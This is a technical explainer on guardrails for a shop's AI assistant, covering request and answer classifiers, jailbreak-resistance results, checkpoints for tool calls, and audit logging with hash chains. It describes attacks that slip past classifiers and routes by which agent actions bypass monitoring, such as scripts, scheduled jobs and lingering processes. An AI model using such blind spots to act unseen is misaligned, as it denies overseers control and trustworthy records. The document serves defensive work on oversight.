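The software counted a prompt as answered if the user received a response that had not been blocked and contained none of 14 refusal phrases, so an answered prompt did not necessarily produce a harmful answer. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful-labelled prompts and judged six of them safe, along with six of the 13 answers that the review blocked. Some of the prompts that got through the review may therefore have received safe answers, in which case Jev was right to allow them.

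How much a guardrail helps also depends on the target model. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered almost three quarters of the harmful-labelled prompts. If a model refused most of them by itself, any guardrail would have fewer answers left to prevent.

The pooled results also depend heavily on AdvBench, whose prompts are easier to recognize. The tiered gate with review let the model answer only 0.6% of those prompts but 18.5% of XSTest's unsafe ones. XSTest's harmless prompts, by contrast, are deliberately misleading, so the 10.8% refusal rate on them is weak evidence of how many ordinary customers a shop would turn away.

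Most importantly for output filtering, Jev reviewed each answer without seeing the prompt, which would severely handicap any reviewer. For example, "Yes, you can leave it on overnight" is fine if the question was about a router but dangerous if it was about a kettle. The study is good evidence against adding this particular reviewer to a well-tuned input gate, but it doesn't test a reviewer that reads both the prompt and the answer.

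### Anthropic's classifiers

Results from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are more favorable to output filtering, although the classifiers cover a much narrower kind of harm. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. The 2025 version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer.

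Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested an early version on a random sample of prompts from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model with ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it further to 0.5%, so the answer classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the request classifier. By comparison, the review in the Jev study stopped seven of 47 harmful-labelled prompts.

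The researchers did not report the answer classifier alone, so these figures don't show which of the two was better. Whichever check came second would have had fewer attacks left to stop. The early version was also so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

A later version was practical to deploy. In the company's tests, it cut the success rate of synthetic attacks seeking chemical weapons information from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

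#### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing revealed attacks in which the answer looked harmless unless it was read alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes it.

The table compares the designs by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It also shows how much computation each design uses, with the older two-classifier design set to 100.

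| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older design and refused fewer ordinary requests. This is the best evidence that an output filter should read the request, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers used a larger model to check answers than in the older design, which may account for some of the improvement. And with only 13 vulnerabilities in one case and two in the other, chance could explain much of the difference. Similarly, finding only one vulnerability in the final system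 doesn't establish that it is safer than the versions just above it.

The reduction in compute is much clearer. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

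The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% may exaggerate the improvement. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations with the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their own version of the two-classifier design, and the drop from that to 0.05% is only about a third.

### Whether guards judge answers better than requests

Many guard models have one mode for requests and another for answers. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of mode matters for judging compliance, meaning whether a described case breaks a written rule on a subject such as data protection or healthcare.

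Four guards scored the same cases in both modes. The description of the case took the place of the user's message in input mode and the assistant's reply in response mode. The metric was AUROC, the chance that a guard gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen compliant case. A guard that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Guard | Input mode | Response mode |
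|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.689 | 0.749 |
| WildGuard | 0.785 | 0.875 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.720 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.885 | 0.908 |

All four did better in response mode. On a second set of benchmarks covering finance, law and medicine, WildGuard scored 0.51 to 0.60 in input mode, which is close to guessing, and 0.78 to 0.97 in response mode.

The text was the same in both modes, but the guard had learned to judge it differently in each, so the result doesn't show that real answers contain more evidence than real requests. A team that uses a guard to check compliance should try both modes before concluding that the guard is poor.

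Manohararajah and Thangarasa found the reverse for general harmful content. They ran six guards on English benchmarks, and all six scored 5 to 8 points lower on answers than on requests, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, for example, scored 89.9 on requests and 83.7 on answers. The two groups of benchmarks contained different items, so the answers may have been harder cases. Either way, the compliance result shouldn't be generalized to every kind of filtering.

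Response mode also doesn't make these guards suitable for enforcing a shop's own rules. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each case or swapped it for another, and the guards' accuracy stayed the same. The guards seem to react to whether a case sounds like a violation. One guard built to follow custom policies identified the correct clause 91% to 95% of the time but hardly changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the behavior.

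Such a filter might flag an answer offering a refund after 40 days regardless of whether the shop's limit was 30 or 60 days. Only models that reasoned step by step avoided the problem, but lengthy reasoning makes the customer wait longer.

### A comparison of stages in household robots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared checks on the instruction given to a simulated household robot, on the robot's plan, and on each movement just before it happens. The study is one of the few that put the same guard at two different stages of the same system, although none of its checks is an output filter.

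The test used 300 harmful instructions, disguised in several ways, and 300 harmless ones. Without a guardrail, 48% of the harmful instructions led to the intended damage in the simulator. The table shows results for three of the guardrails, one of them applied at two stages, with a GPT-4o-based robot. All three guardrails read only text.

| Guardrail and stage | Harmful instructions that passed | Instructions that led to harm | Harmless instructions blocked |
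|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard on the instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard on the plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| AgentSpec on each movement | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| RoboSafe on each movement | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% |

Llama Guard did worse when it checked the plan instead of the instruction, even though the plan gave it more concrete information. It missed slightly more harmful instructions and wrongly blocked eight times as many harmless ones. A later check helps only if the guard can use the extra information.

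The two guardrails that check each movement, AgentSpec and RoboSafe, run at the same point but had very different results. AgentSpec applies fixed rules and let most attacks through, while RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about each movement and stopped almost all of them. Wang and colleagues attribute RoboSafe's low miss rate to its late position. But it let through 7% of harmful instructions and 9% of harmless ones, so it blocked most instructions whether or not they were harmful. The robot completed 11% of its harmless tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

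Llama Guard stopped the robot sooner when it checked the instruction than when it checked the plan. It blocked instructions after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot spent on the same task, and plans after 30% to 88%. Checks on each movement often intervened after the robot had already carried out part of the plan.

The test favors early checks in one respect, because the harm always came from the instruction and never from planted text that the robot found later.

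### The arithmetic of two checks

A shop can use both a request check and an output filter. Suppose either one can stop an answer, and let m₁ and m₂ be their false negative rates and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. If their errors are independent, then

share of harmful cases missed by both = m₁ × m₂

share of legitimate cases wrongly refused = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Suppose the request check misses 10% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones, while the output filter misses 20% and wrongly blocks 1%. Together they miss 2% and wrongly block about 3%. In the cascades used for request screening, by contrast, the second check can overrule the first, so misses accumulate and wrongful blocks decrease.

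The combined miss rate is usually higher than m₁ × m₂ because both checks tend to fail on the same cases. Some requests are hard for any guard to judge. A request in innocent language is also likely to produce an answer in innocent language, which may mislead the output filter just as the request misled the first check. And if both checks use the same model or training data, they share its weaknesses, as in the Jev study, where one model judged both the prompts and the answers.

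The correlation between the two checks' misses, ρ, shows how much this matters:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined miss rate from 2% to 8%. The output filter then removes only a fifth of the misses left by the request check, compared with four fifths if the errors were independent. If wrongful blocks are correlated to the same degree, the two checks often refuse the same customers, but this lowers the combined rate of wrongful blocks only from about 3% to 2.3%.

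Cunningham and colleagues looked for checks whose errors overlap less. They compared the scores of a probe and two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the system. The probe's scores correlated less with those of the small external classifier than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, which needed more compute. All three had learned from similar training data, so the advantage probably came from the probe's access to the main model's internal activity.

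Running an output filter on the harmful cases that the request check missed shows how much the filter adds. A low miss rate on the complete test set can be misleading, because most of the cases the filter catches may be ones the request check would have blocked anyway. Attackers who can retry make the problem worse, since they will keep whatever gets past both checks.

### The four checkpoints side by side

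| Checkpoint | What it sees | What it can prevent | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's message, plus earlier messages and account details if the harness passes them on | The search, every tool call and the answer, if the harness waits for the verdict | A short wait before work starts; refusals of requests that the model would have answered safely | Planted instructions in documents; the assistant's own mistakes; harm that appears only in the answer |
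| Retrieved text and tool results | The returned text, sometimes with the user's task | The model reading a planted instruction | A check on every result; lost information if it blocks a useful page | Harm in the request itself; anything the search or tool has already done |
| The proposed tool call | The tool and its arguments, sometimes with the request and earlier results | The action, including one that nobody can reverse | Microseconds for fixed rules, or an extra model run for a judge; interrupted tasks | Wrong calls that look authorized; leaked data or false claims in the answer |
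| The answer | The text written so far or the whole answer, sometimes with the request and documents | The user reading leaked data, unsupported claims or harmful advice | A wait for the text, or the risk that the user reads it before the verdict; computing power spent on blocked answers | Searches and actions that have already happened; harm that is apparent only from a request it doesn't receive |

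## Actions that pass no checkpoint

A guardrail can check only what passes through the point where the developer installed it. Suppose the shop puts a proxy in front of its refund tool and also lets the assistant run small scripts to tidy the product catalog. A script can change a price file or contact another server without sending anything through the proxy. The proxy's error rates cover only the calls it receives, so they don't apply to these actions. Coverage (the share of actions that reach a check) is therefore separate from accuracy (how often the check is right).

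Current products have these gaps. In OpenAI's agent software, tool guardrails run on functions that the developer defines, but not on tools that OpenAI hosts or on the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and editing files. Claude Code has an optional sandbox where the operating system limits which files and websites shell commands can reach. According to Anthropic, the agent's file tools and any local tool servers run outside this sandbox. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without the sandbox.

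### Fifteen paths to an effect

The November 2026 study *guardscope* lists 15 paths by which an assistant's decision can take effect, and identifies which of them a guardrail can check from each of four main positions. The first is a gateway between the harness and its tool servers, like the shop's proxy. The second is the harness's own permission system, which decides whether each tool may run. The third is a policy engine that applies written rules inside the harness process. The fourth is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must send it a request, called a system call, whenever they open a file, start another program or send data over a network.

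The table shows seven of the 15 paths. The permission system and the policy engine share a column because they cover the same paths.

| Path | Gateway | Permission system or policy engine | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a remote tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine | Checked only if routed through the gateway | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
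| Direct connection to another computer | Bypassed, unless network rules block it | Bypassed | Checked |
| File operation by the harness's own code | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that keeps running after the tool call ends | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends on what the guardrail monitors |

A scheduled job can bypass a check without any hostile intent. If the assistant schedules a price update for 2 a.m., the scheduler starts the job that night. The assistant makes no tool call at that time, so a check on tool calls isn't triggered.

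Five paths bypass every position except the kernel. Three are in the last rows of the table, and the other two are requests through a local go-between program and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives the shop more detail about the same tool calls, but neither check covers these five paths.

The paper's broader conclusion, that combining the positions outside the kernel adds information but not coverage, is too strong for the other ten paths. By the paper's own analysis, a gateway with strict network rules prevents direct connections, which the permission system misses. A gateway can also check some calls that one tool makes to another.

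One of the five is also doubtful for some harnesses. *guardscope* cites Claude Code's file tools as an example of operations that bypass the permission system, but Anthropic states that Claude Code applies its permission rules before any tool runs, including the file tools. Auto mode lets edits inside the project skip its classifier, but that is a choice about which actions to review.

### Broad coverage or detailed information

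The kernel covers the most paths but provides the least information about each action.

| Position | Paths checked, on paper | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1 of 15, or 3 if it also handles local tool servers | The full content of each request it receives |
| Permission system | 5 of 15 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Policy engine | 5 of 15 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 of 15 | File paths, network addresses and which program started which |

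These counts leave out paths that a position covers only in some set-ups. The policy engine's entry is also too narrow for some products. For example, the paper puts Progent in this group, but Progent has rules that also use tool names.

A gateway can distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one because it receives the arguments. Both may look to a kernel check like the same program connecting to the same payment company. Kernel events don't identify the tool or the customer's session behind them, and they include activity from unrelated programs on the machine. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a file write looks the same at this level whether it came from sound reasoning or from a poisoned entry in the agent's memory.

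Checks on tool calls have the opposite weakness, because they examine a tool's description and arguments, not what the tool does once it starts. In a case from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asked for a database update and the agent ran exactly the command requested. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables.

### Testing the coverage

*guardscope* built eight deployments: one with no guardrail, three with a gateway, one with the harness's permission system, one with that system plus a gateway, one with a policy engine, and one with a kernel guardrail. It ran the same 15 actions on each, and these used only four of the paths. A replay program issued the actions in place of a language model, so every run was identical.

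Before each run, the guardrail had to block a test action and log the block. This check catches a guardrail that is running without any rules. The study's main gateway came from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. The toolkit's dashboard can still show the status "governed" in that case.

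During the run, a separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. The software then matched the guardrail's records with the sensor's:

- **Checked** means that the guardrail recorded a decision about the action. If the decision was to deny it, the sensor's record also had to show that the action never happened.
- **Bypassed** means that the action took effect without a decision.
- **Prevented** means that something outside the guardrail's policy, such as a network filter, stopped the action.

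The simplest gateway checked only calls to remote tool servers. Strict network rules prevented two direct connections, and routing local tool servers through the gateway let it check their calls too. The permission system and the policy engine each checked all seven tool calls in the workload but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes, program launches and access to credentials. Adding a gateway to the permission system left the same eight actions unchecked.

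The kernel guardrail, ActPlane, allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message, although the analysis had marked the paths for tool calls as checked from the kernel. A kernel guardrail covers only the events its developers have attached it to, so a given product may cover much less than the 13 of 15 that are possible from the kernel.

ActPlane and the permission system missed almost entirely different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, though the researchers did not run that combination.

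The test leaves 11 of the 15 paths unmeasured, including four of the five that only the kernel covers. The study's one kernel product loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested. "Checked" means only that the guardrail made a decision, so one that wrongly approved every action it received could still have perfect coverage.

### How well a kernel guardrail judges

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product for accuracy, using 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history. For each rule, an AI agent wrote two sequences of actions that followed it and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one put the forbidden step in a script, and one hid it behind a harmless-looking command.

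ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three guardrails that check tool calls. All four systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call checks detected almost none of the indirect ones. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, while the other three each interfered with 24 to 28. The researchers who built ActPlane also built the benchmark, and designed it around the indirect paths that tool-call checks miss.

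The agent also needs an explanation when the kernel blocks an action. An operating system normally returns only an error code, and agents given just that code went on to comply after 31% of detections. When ActPlane named the broken rule and explained how to follow it, agents complied after 98% of detections.

There are many rules that a kernel guardrail cannot enforce. Of 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 projects, ActPlane could enforce 45%. Most of the rest concerned the contents of files or the agent's reasoning and style. In a separate test on office and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. The 28 it missed included harmful messages and changes made inside another service, such as changes to its database. The shop's refunds also happen inside another service, on the payment company's computers, where the shop has no access to the kernel.

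### Joining the positions

Some designs try to give a kernel check the information it lacks. *AgentKernel* evaluates a tool call using the agent's identity and the sources of its input, then turns the result into a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces while the tool runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that holds each system call before it takes effect. The system uses a stored profile to decide common calls and sends the rest to a language model, which uses the task and the tool call to assess whether the operation is necessary and safe.

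An organization can also block unchecked paths instead of adding checks to them. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses network rules in the kernel to make the guardrail the only route to other computers. If a developer forgets to connect a new tool to the guardrail, the tool's outside requests fail instead of going through unchecked. The rules don't cover file access or communication between programs on the same machine.

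Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine if the user wants file tools and tool servers behind the same boundary as shell commands. The boundary limits what an action can reach, while the permission system controls whether the action is allowed. Neither replaces the other. For example, an agent confined to a shop's order system can still refund the wrong order.

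### Finding actions that no guardrail recorded

An action that bypasses a guardrail leaves no entry in the guardrail's log, so the log can't reveal gaps in the guardrail's coverage. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a kernel-level gateway, withdraws an earlier claim that the gateway checked all 123 paths. The paper now claims full coverage for two kinds of request and discloses six unchecked paths for a third kind.

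The shop can look for gaps by comparing its guardrail's records with the payment company's statement, which lists every refund issued and isn't produced by the assistant. A refund on the statement with no matching decision bypassed the guardrail, and an approved refund that is missing from the statement never went through. Checking for missing refunds is necessary because some logs, including those of Microsoft's toolkit, record what the agent attempted and whether the guardrail allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

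This is harder when the independent record is incomplete. Suppose the assistant's logs contain 200 changes to delivery notes. At the end of the day, the order database still shows 120 of them, because later edits overwrote the other 80. It also shows 30 changes that appear in no log. If unlogged changes survive as often as logged ones, then

changes missing from both records = (in the logs only × in the database only) / in both = 80 × 30 / 120 = 20

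so the assistant made about 250 changes in total. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly interrupting the software that delivers the logs. The 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Without the record of the final state, it did so in only 10 runs, because both logs lost entries during the same outages. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs for technical problems, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. All the runs used one test system.

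Numbering the gateway's entries and looking for gaps is simpler than capture-recapture, but an action that bypasses the gateway never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. In a simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, intervals based on the numbering contained the true total in 0.2% of trials, compared with 93% for capture-recapture.

The estimate depends on the assumption about unlogged changes. When Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show, the interval contained the true total in only 19% of trials and was barely wider than before. If the unlogged scripts mostly made changes that later edits overwrote, the shop's estimate would be too low, and the error would not be visible in the result.

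## Recording answers, refusals and escalations

A guardrail writes a log entry, called a decision record, for each verdict it gives. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a refund and the customer complains three weeks later. By then the shop may have switched to a new model or edited its returns policy, so repeating the request proves little. The employee who handles the complaint has to work out what happened from stored records.

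### Traces, security logs and audit logs

A debugging trace helps developers find slow or broken steps. It consists of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model run or a tool call, and its start and end times. To save storage, teams often keep only a sample of traces and delete even those after a few weeks. If the shop keeps 1% of its traces, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of the disputed refund.

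A security log lists events that may point to an attack or misuse, such as failed logins, blocked tool calls and changes to permissions. It usually leaves out ordinary activity, so a refund that the checks wrongly approved might not appear in it.

An audit log lets other people reconstruct a case later, possibly including people with reason to distrust the team that runs the assistant. It therefore has to record every case, including approvals, and nobody on that team should be able to change it unnoticed.

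The harness can feed the trace, the security log and the audit log from the same events. When a rule blocks a refund, the trace might show that the rule took 40 microseconds. The security log might raise an alert because this was the customer's fifth blocked refund that day, and the audit log would keep the full record of the case.

### The fields of a record

| Field | What a reviewer can learn from it |
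|---|---|
| Time of each step | Whether a check finished before the action it guards |
| User and session identifiers | Whose account and which conversation were involved |
| Versions of the model, prompt, policy and checks | Whether a rerun would test the same system |
| The request, and the text that each check read | What a check had a chance to catch |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | What the model had read |
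| Tool calls, with arguments and raw results | What the assistant tried and what came back |
| Each check's score, threshold and verdict | Which check decided, and how close the decision was |
| Final outcome and the text shown to the user | What the user received |
| Who took over, when, and what they decided | Who made the last decision |

Several fields are easy to record incorrectly. A developer may request a model by a general name while the provider serves a particular version, so the record needs both names. It also needs the threshold for each score, since the score means little without it. If an output filter cuts off an answer that is already appearing on screen, the record needs both the text the customer could read and the longer text the model wrote.

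### A refused refund, entry by entry

In this example, a customer wants the refund for the cracked kettle on a different card from the one they paid with. The harness stores the following details once for the whole case:

- **Case:** R-20817, December 3, 2026
- **Customer and session:** C-7f31, logged in, session S-5528
- **Main model:** "shop-model" requested, "shop-model-2026-11-18" served
- **Prompt and policy:** system prompt 41, returns policy 12

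It then adds an entry for each step. T-1 and T-2 refer to the full texts, which the shop keeps in a separate store.

| Entry | Time | Component | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07.1 | Harness | Customer requests a refund for a cracked kettle to CARD-2 (text T-1) |
| 2 | 14:02:07.2 | Request check 3.2 | Read T-1. Score 0.04, threshold 0.50: allow |
| 3 | 14:02:07.4 | Search | Query "refund cracked kettle". Returned the returns policy, version 12, and the damaged-items page, version 4 |
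| 4 | 14:02:07.5 | Document check 2.0 | Read both pages. Highest score 0.02, threshold 0.30: allow |
| 5 | 14:02:08.6 | Main model | Proposes order lookup for customer C-7f31 |
| 6 | 14:02:08.6 | Call rules 12.3 | Account matches the logged-in customer: allow |
| 7 | 14:02:08.8 | Order tool | Raw result: order 5519, kettle $40, toaster $55, delivered December 1, paid with CARD-1 |
| 8 | 14:02:08.9 | Document check 2.0 | Read the raw result. Score 0.01, threshold 0.30: allow |
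| 9 | 14:02:09.9 | Main model | Proposes refund: order 5519, kettle, $40, to CARD-2 |
| 10 | 14:02:09.9 | Call rules 12.3 | Rule 7 (original card or gift card only). CARD-2 differs from CARD-1: block |
| 11 | 14:02:09.9 | Harness | Refund tool not run. Reason returned to the model |
| 12 | 14:02:11.4 | Main model | Answer offers the original card, a gift card or a member of staff (text T-2) |
| 13 | 14:02:11.5 | Answer check 1.4 | Read T-1 and T-2. Score 0.03, threshold 0.50: allow. T-2 shown in full |
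| 14 | 14:03:40.2 | Harness | Customer presses the button for staff. Entries 1 to 13 sent to the refunds team |
| 15 | 14:09:12.0 | Employee E-14 | Takes over. Issues a $40 gift card because the original card has expired |
| 16 | 14:09:13.1 | Harness | Outcome: refund to CARD-2 blocked by rule 7, case settled by E-14 |

The fixed rules have no score or threshold, so entries 6 and 10 instead record the condition that decided the verdict. Six of the shop's seven checks ran. The seventh examines the payment system's confirmation, and there was none because the refund never went out.

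For the escalation, the record needs to include the time the harness sent the case and the time an employee took it, which here show that the customer waited five and a half minutes. It also needs to include what the employee received, because someone who had only a one-line summary might have decided differently from someone who had the first 13 entries.

The record gives the order of events, but the reviewer has to infer how they are connected. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues distinguish execution provenance, which links each step and piece of text to the ones it led to, from evidence tracing, which links each claim or action to the text that supports or contradicts it. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in an assistant's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

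In the refund case, the order record supports the $40 price and the payment with CARD-1. Only the customer's message supports the claim that the kettle arrived cracked. A reviewer who wants to know whether the gift card was justified would have to look for a photo or ask the courier.

A list of sources can't replace the record of steps, because different runs can use the same sources. For example, two assistants might both rely on order 5519 to justify a refund, though only one waited for the check to finish.

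The survey also classifies records by how software produced them and how well it protects them against changes. If the harness records that it copied the order number from entry 7 into entry 9, that link is more reliable than one a language model infers from the transcript a week later. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of protection against tampering and no benchmark that tested the complete chain of links. They expanded the collection from 15 initial works and had no independent second coder, so they may have missed some works.

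### What OpenTelemetry covers

If the shop invents its own field names, any outside software that reads the log will need them translated. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces, metrics and logs, publishes shared field names. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers much of the refund record, but most of the useful content is off by default.

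| Part of the refund record | Field in the conventions | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Conversation ID | Yes, if available |
| Model | Name requested and name served | Yes, if available |
| Request, system prompt and answer | Full text | No |
| Retrieved documents | At least an ID and a match score | No |
| Tool calls | Arguments and result | No |
| Checks | No guardrail operation | – |

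OpenTelemetry leaves the text out because it is often large and likely to contain personal information. For live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting references in the trace. The shop can then give fewer people access to customers' messages than to response times. The function that uploads the content should run even for traces that sampling discards, so a shop could keep every case for audit while saving only 1% of its traces. The April version did not yet specify how to write the references, and its section on streamed answers was empty.

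A document's ID and match score are also not enough for an audit. If the shop edits its returns policy in January, an ID logged in December will point to the new text. The worked record therefore includes the version number, which helps only if the shop keeps the old versions.

The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. That repository had no official release as of August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the software company TrueFoundry (Wang, 2026). Some names have also changed. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The project tells older software to keep writing the old names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. Two parts of one assistant may therefore record the same fact under different names,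 and a reviewer who searches for only one name would miss entries.

Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) recommends converting incoming records to the organization's own format, so that a new name requires changing only the conversion. Kovrr, which sells software for combining such records, also notes that the conventions don't cover whether the user had permission to see the data or whether an output complied with policy. It considers the second omission deliberate, because a standard verdict would need a standard policy and every organization has its own.

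That is a good reason not to standardize what counts as a violation, but a standard could still have fields for a check's name, threshold and verdict. The closest existing format is an event for evaluation results, which Wang describes as having fields for a score, a label and an explanation.

Vendors have added their own fields. Microsoft has an OpenTelemetry package that records the guardrail and policy involved, what was evaluated, and the resulting decision. NVIDIA's guardrail software also produces OpenTelemetry spans, but its two engines don't fill in the same fields. An organization that combines products may have to reconcile several formats before it can count what its guardrails blocked.

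### Making changes detectable

The refund record is weak evidence if the shop's staff could have edited it after the complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. Each new fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry i, fᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.

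As a toy example, suppose each entry is just a refund amount, and its fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of that amount and three times the previous fingerprint. The chain starts from 0. Later, someone changes the first amount from $40 to $45.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $40, later $45 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 3 × 0 + 45 = 45 |
| 2: $95 | 3 × 40 + 95 = 215, so 15 | 3 × 45 + 95 = 230, so 30 |
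| 3: $12 | 3 × 15 + 12 = 57 | 3 × 30 + 12 = 102, so 02 |

A reviewer checks the log by recomputing every fingerprint, starting with the first entry. The result is 02 instead of the stored 57, so something has changed. Removing the second entry would give 32, and swapping the first two would give 87.

The toy function is easy to defeat because a first entry of $140 has the same fingerprint as one of $40. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints and is designed to make it impractical to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

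However, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every fingerprint. The shop therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a place its staff can't alter, such as to an outside auditor every midnight. If an employee then edits Thursday's refund on Friday, the recomputed chain no longer matches the auditor's copy. An edit made before midnight on Thursday would still go unnoticed, so sending fingerprints more often leaves less time for tampering. The auditor can also use the copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

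An intact chain does not prove that an entry was true. If a faulty harness writes "allow" for a check that never ran, the chain preserves the false entry. The timestamps come from the harness's clock, which may also be wrong.

Linked fingerprints also don't prove that the log is complete. An event that the harness never wrote has no fingerprint, and the entries on either side of it link up normally. OpenTelemetry (2026) similarly notes in a November blog post that an empty monitoring dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting.

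The harness can reveal some gaps in the log by writing an entry before and after each tool call, because a crash in between leaves the first entry unmatched. It can also write a routine entry every minute, so that an hour of lost records looks different from an hour without customers. Neither method reveals an action that bypassed the harness. Detecting one requires an independent record, such as the payment company's statement.

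### Redaction and pseudonyms

Customers may mention addresses, illnesses or card numbers in their messages, and a full log exposes these to everyone who can read it. The shop can redact these details, or refer to customers by pseudonyms such as C-7f31 and separately store the list that links the pseudonyms to real people.

Masking can destroy the evidence that explains a decision. Rule 7 blocked the refund because it would have gone to a different card from the one used to pay for the order. If the software had replaced both card numbers with "[CARD]", the reviewer would see that a refund to [CARD] was refused for an order paid with [CARD], and the rule would look broken. With the labels CARD-1 and CARD-2, the numbers stay hidden and the reviewer can still see that the cards differ.

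Using the same pseudonym for a customer in every case has a similar benefit, because a reviewer can notice that C-7f31 has asked for six refunds in a week. But a longer history under one pseudonym makes it easier to guess who the customer is.

A plain hash of a personal detail makes a poor pseudonym. The last four digits of a card number, for example, have only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who knows the hash function can hash them all and see which one matches. Random codes avoid this problem, as does a hash that includes a secret key.

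Redaction also makes it harder to repeat a check. If the request check read the customer's full message but the log contains only the masked version, a reviewer who reruns the check may get a different score and not know whether the masking or a change in the check caused it. The redaction software might also mask part of an instruction planted in a retrieved document because that part looks like an email address.

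TrueFoundry has a setting that removes inputs and outputs from exported records but keeps token counts, response times and model details. From such a record, the employee could tell that the assistant answered in 4.4 seconds, but not why it refused the refund.

Deleting a customer's message also conflicts with the hash chain, because removing text from an old entry changes the entry's fingerprint. A shop can avoid this by keeping the message outside the chain, as with T-1, and including only the message's fingerprint in the entry. After the shop deletes the message, the chain still passes the check, and a reviewer can tell that a message existed but can't read it. Because a short message is easy to guess, the software should add random characters before computing the fingerprint and delete them along with the message. How long the shop has to keep the text is a legal question.

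### Why "refused" is too coarse

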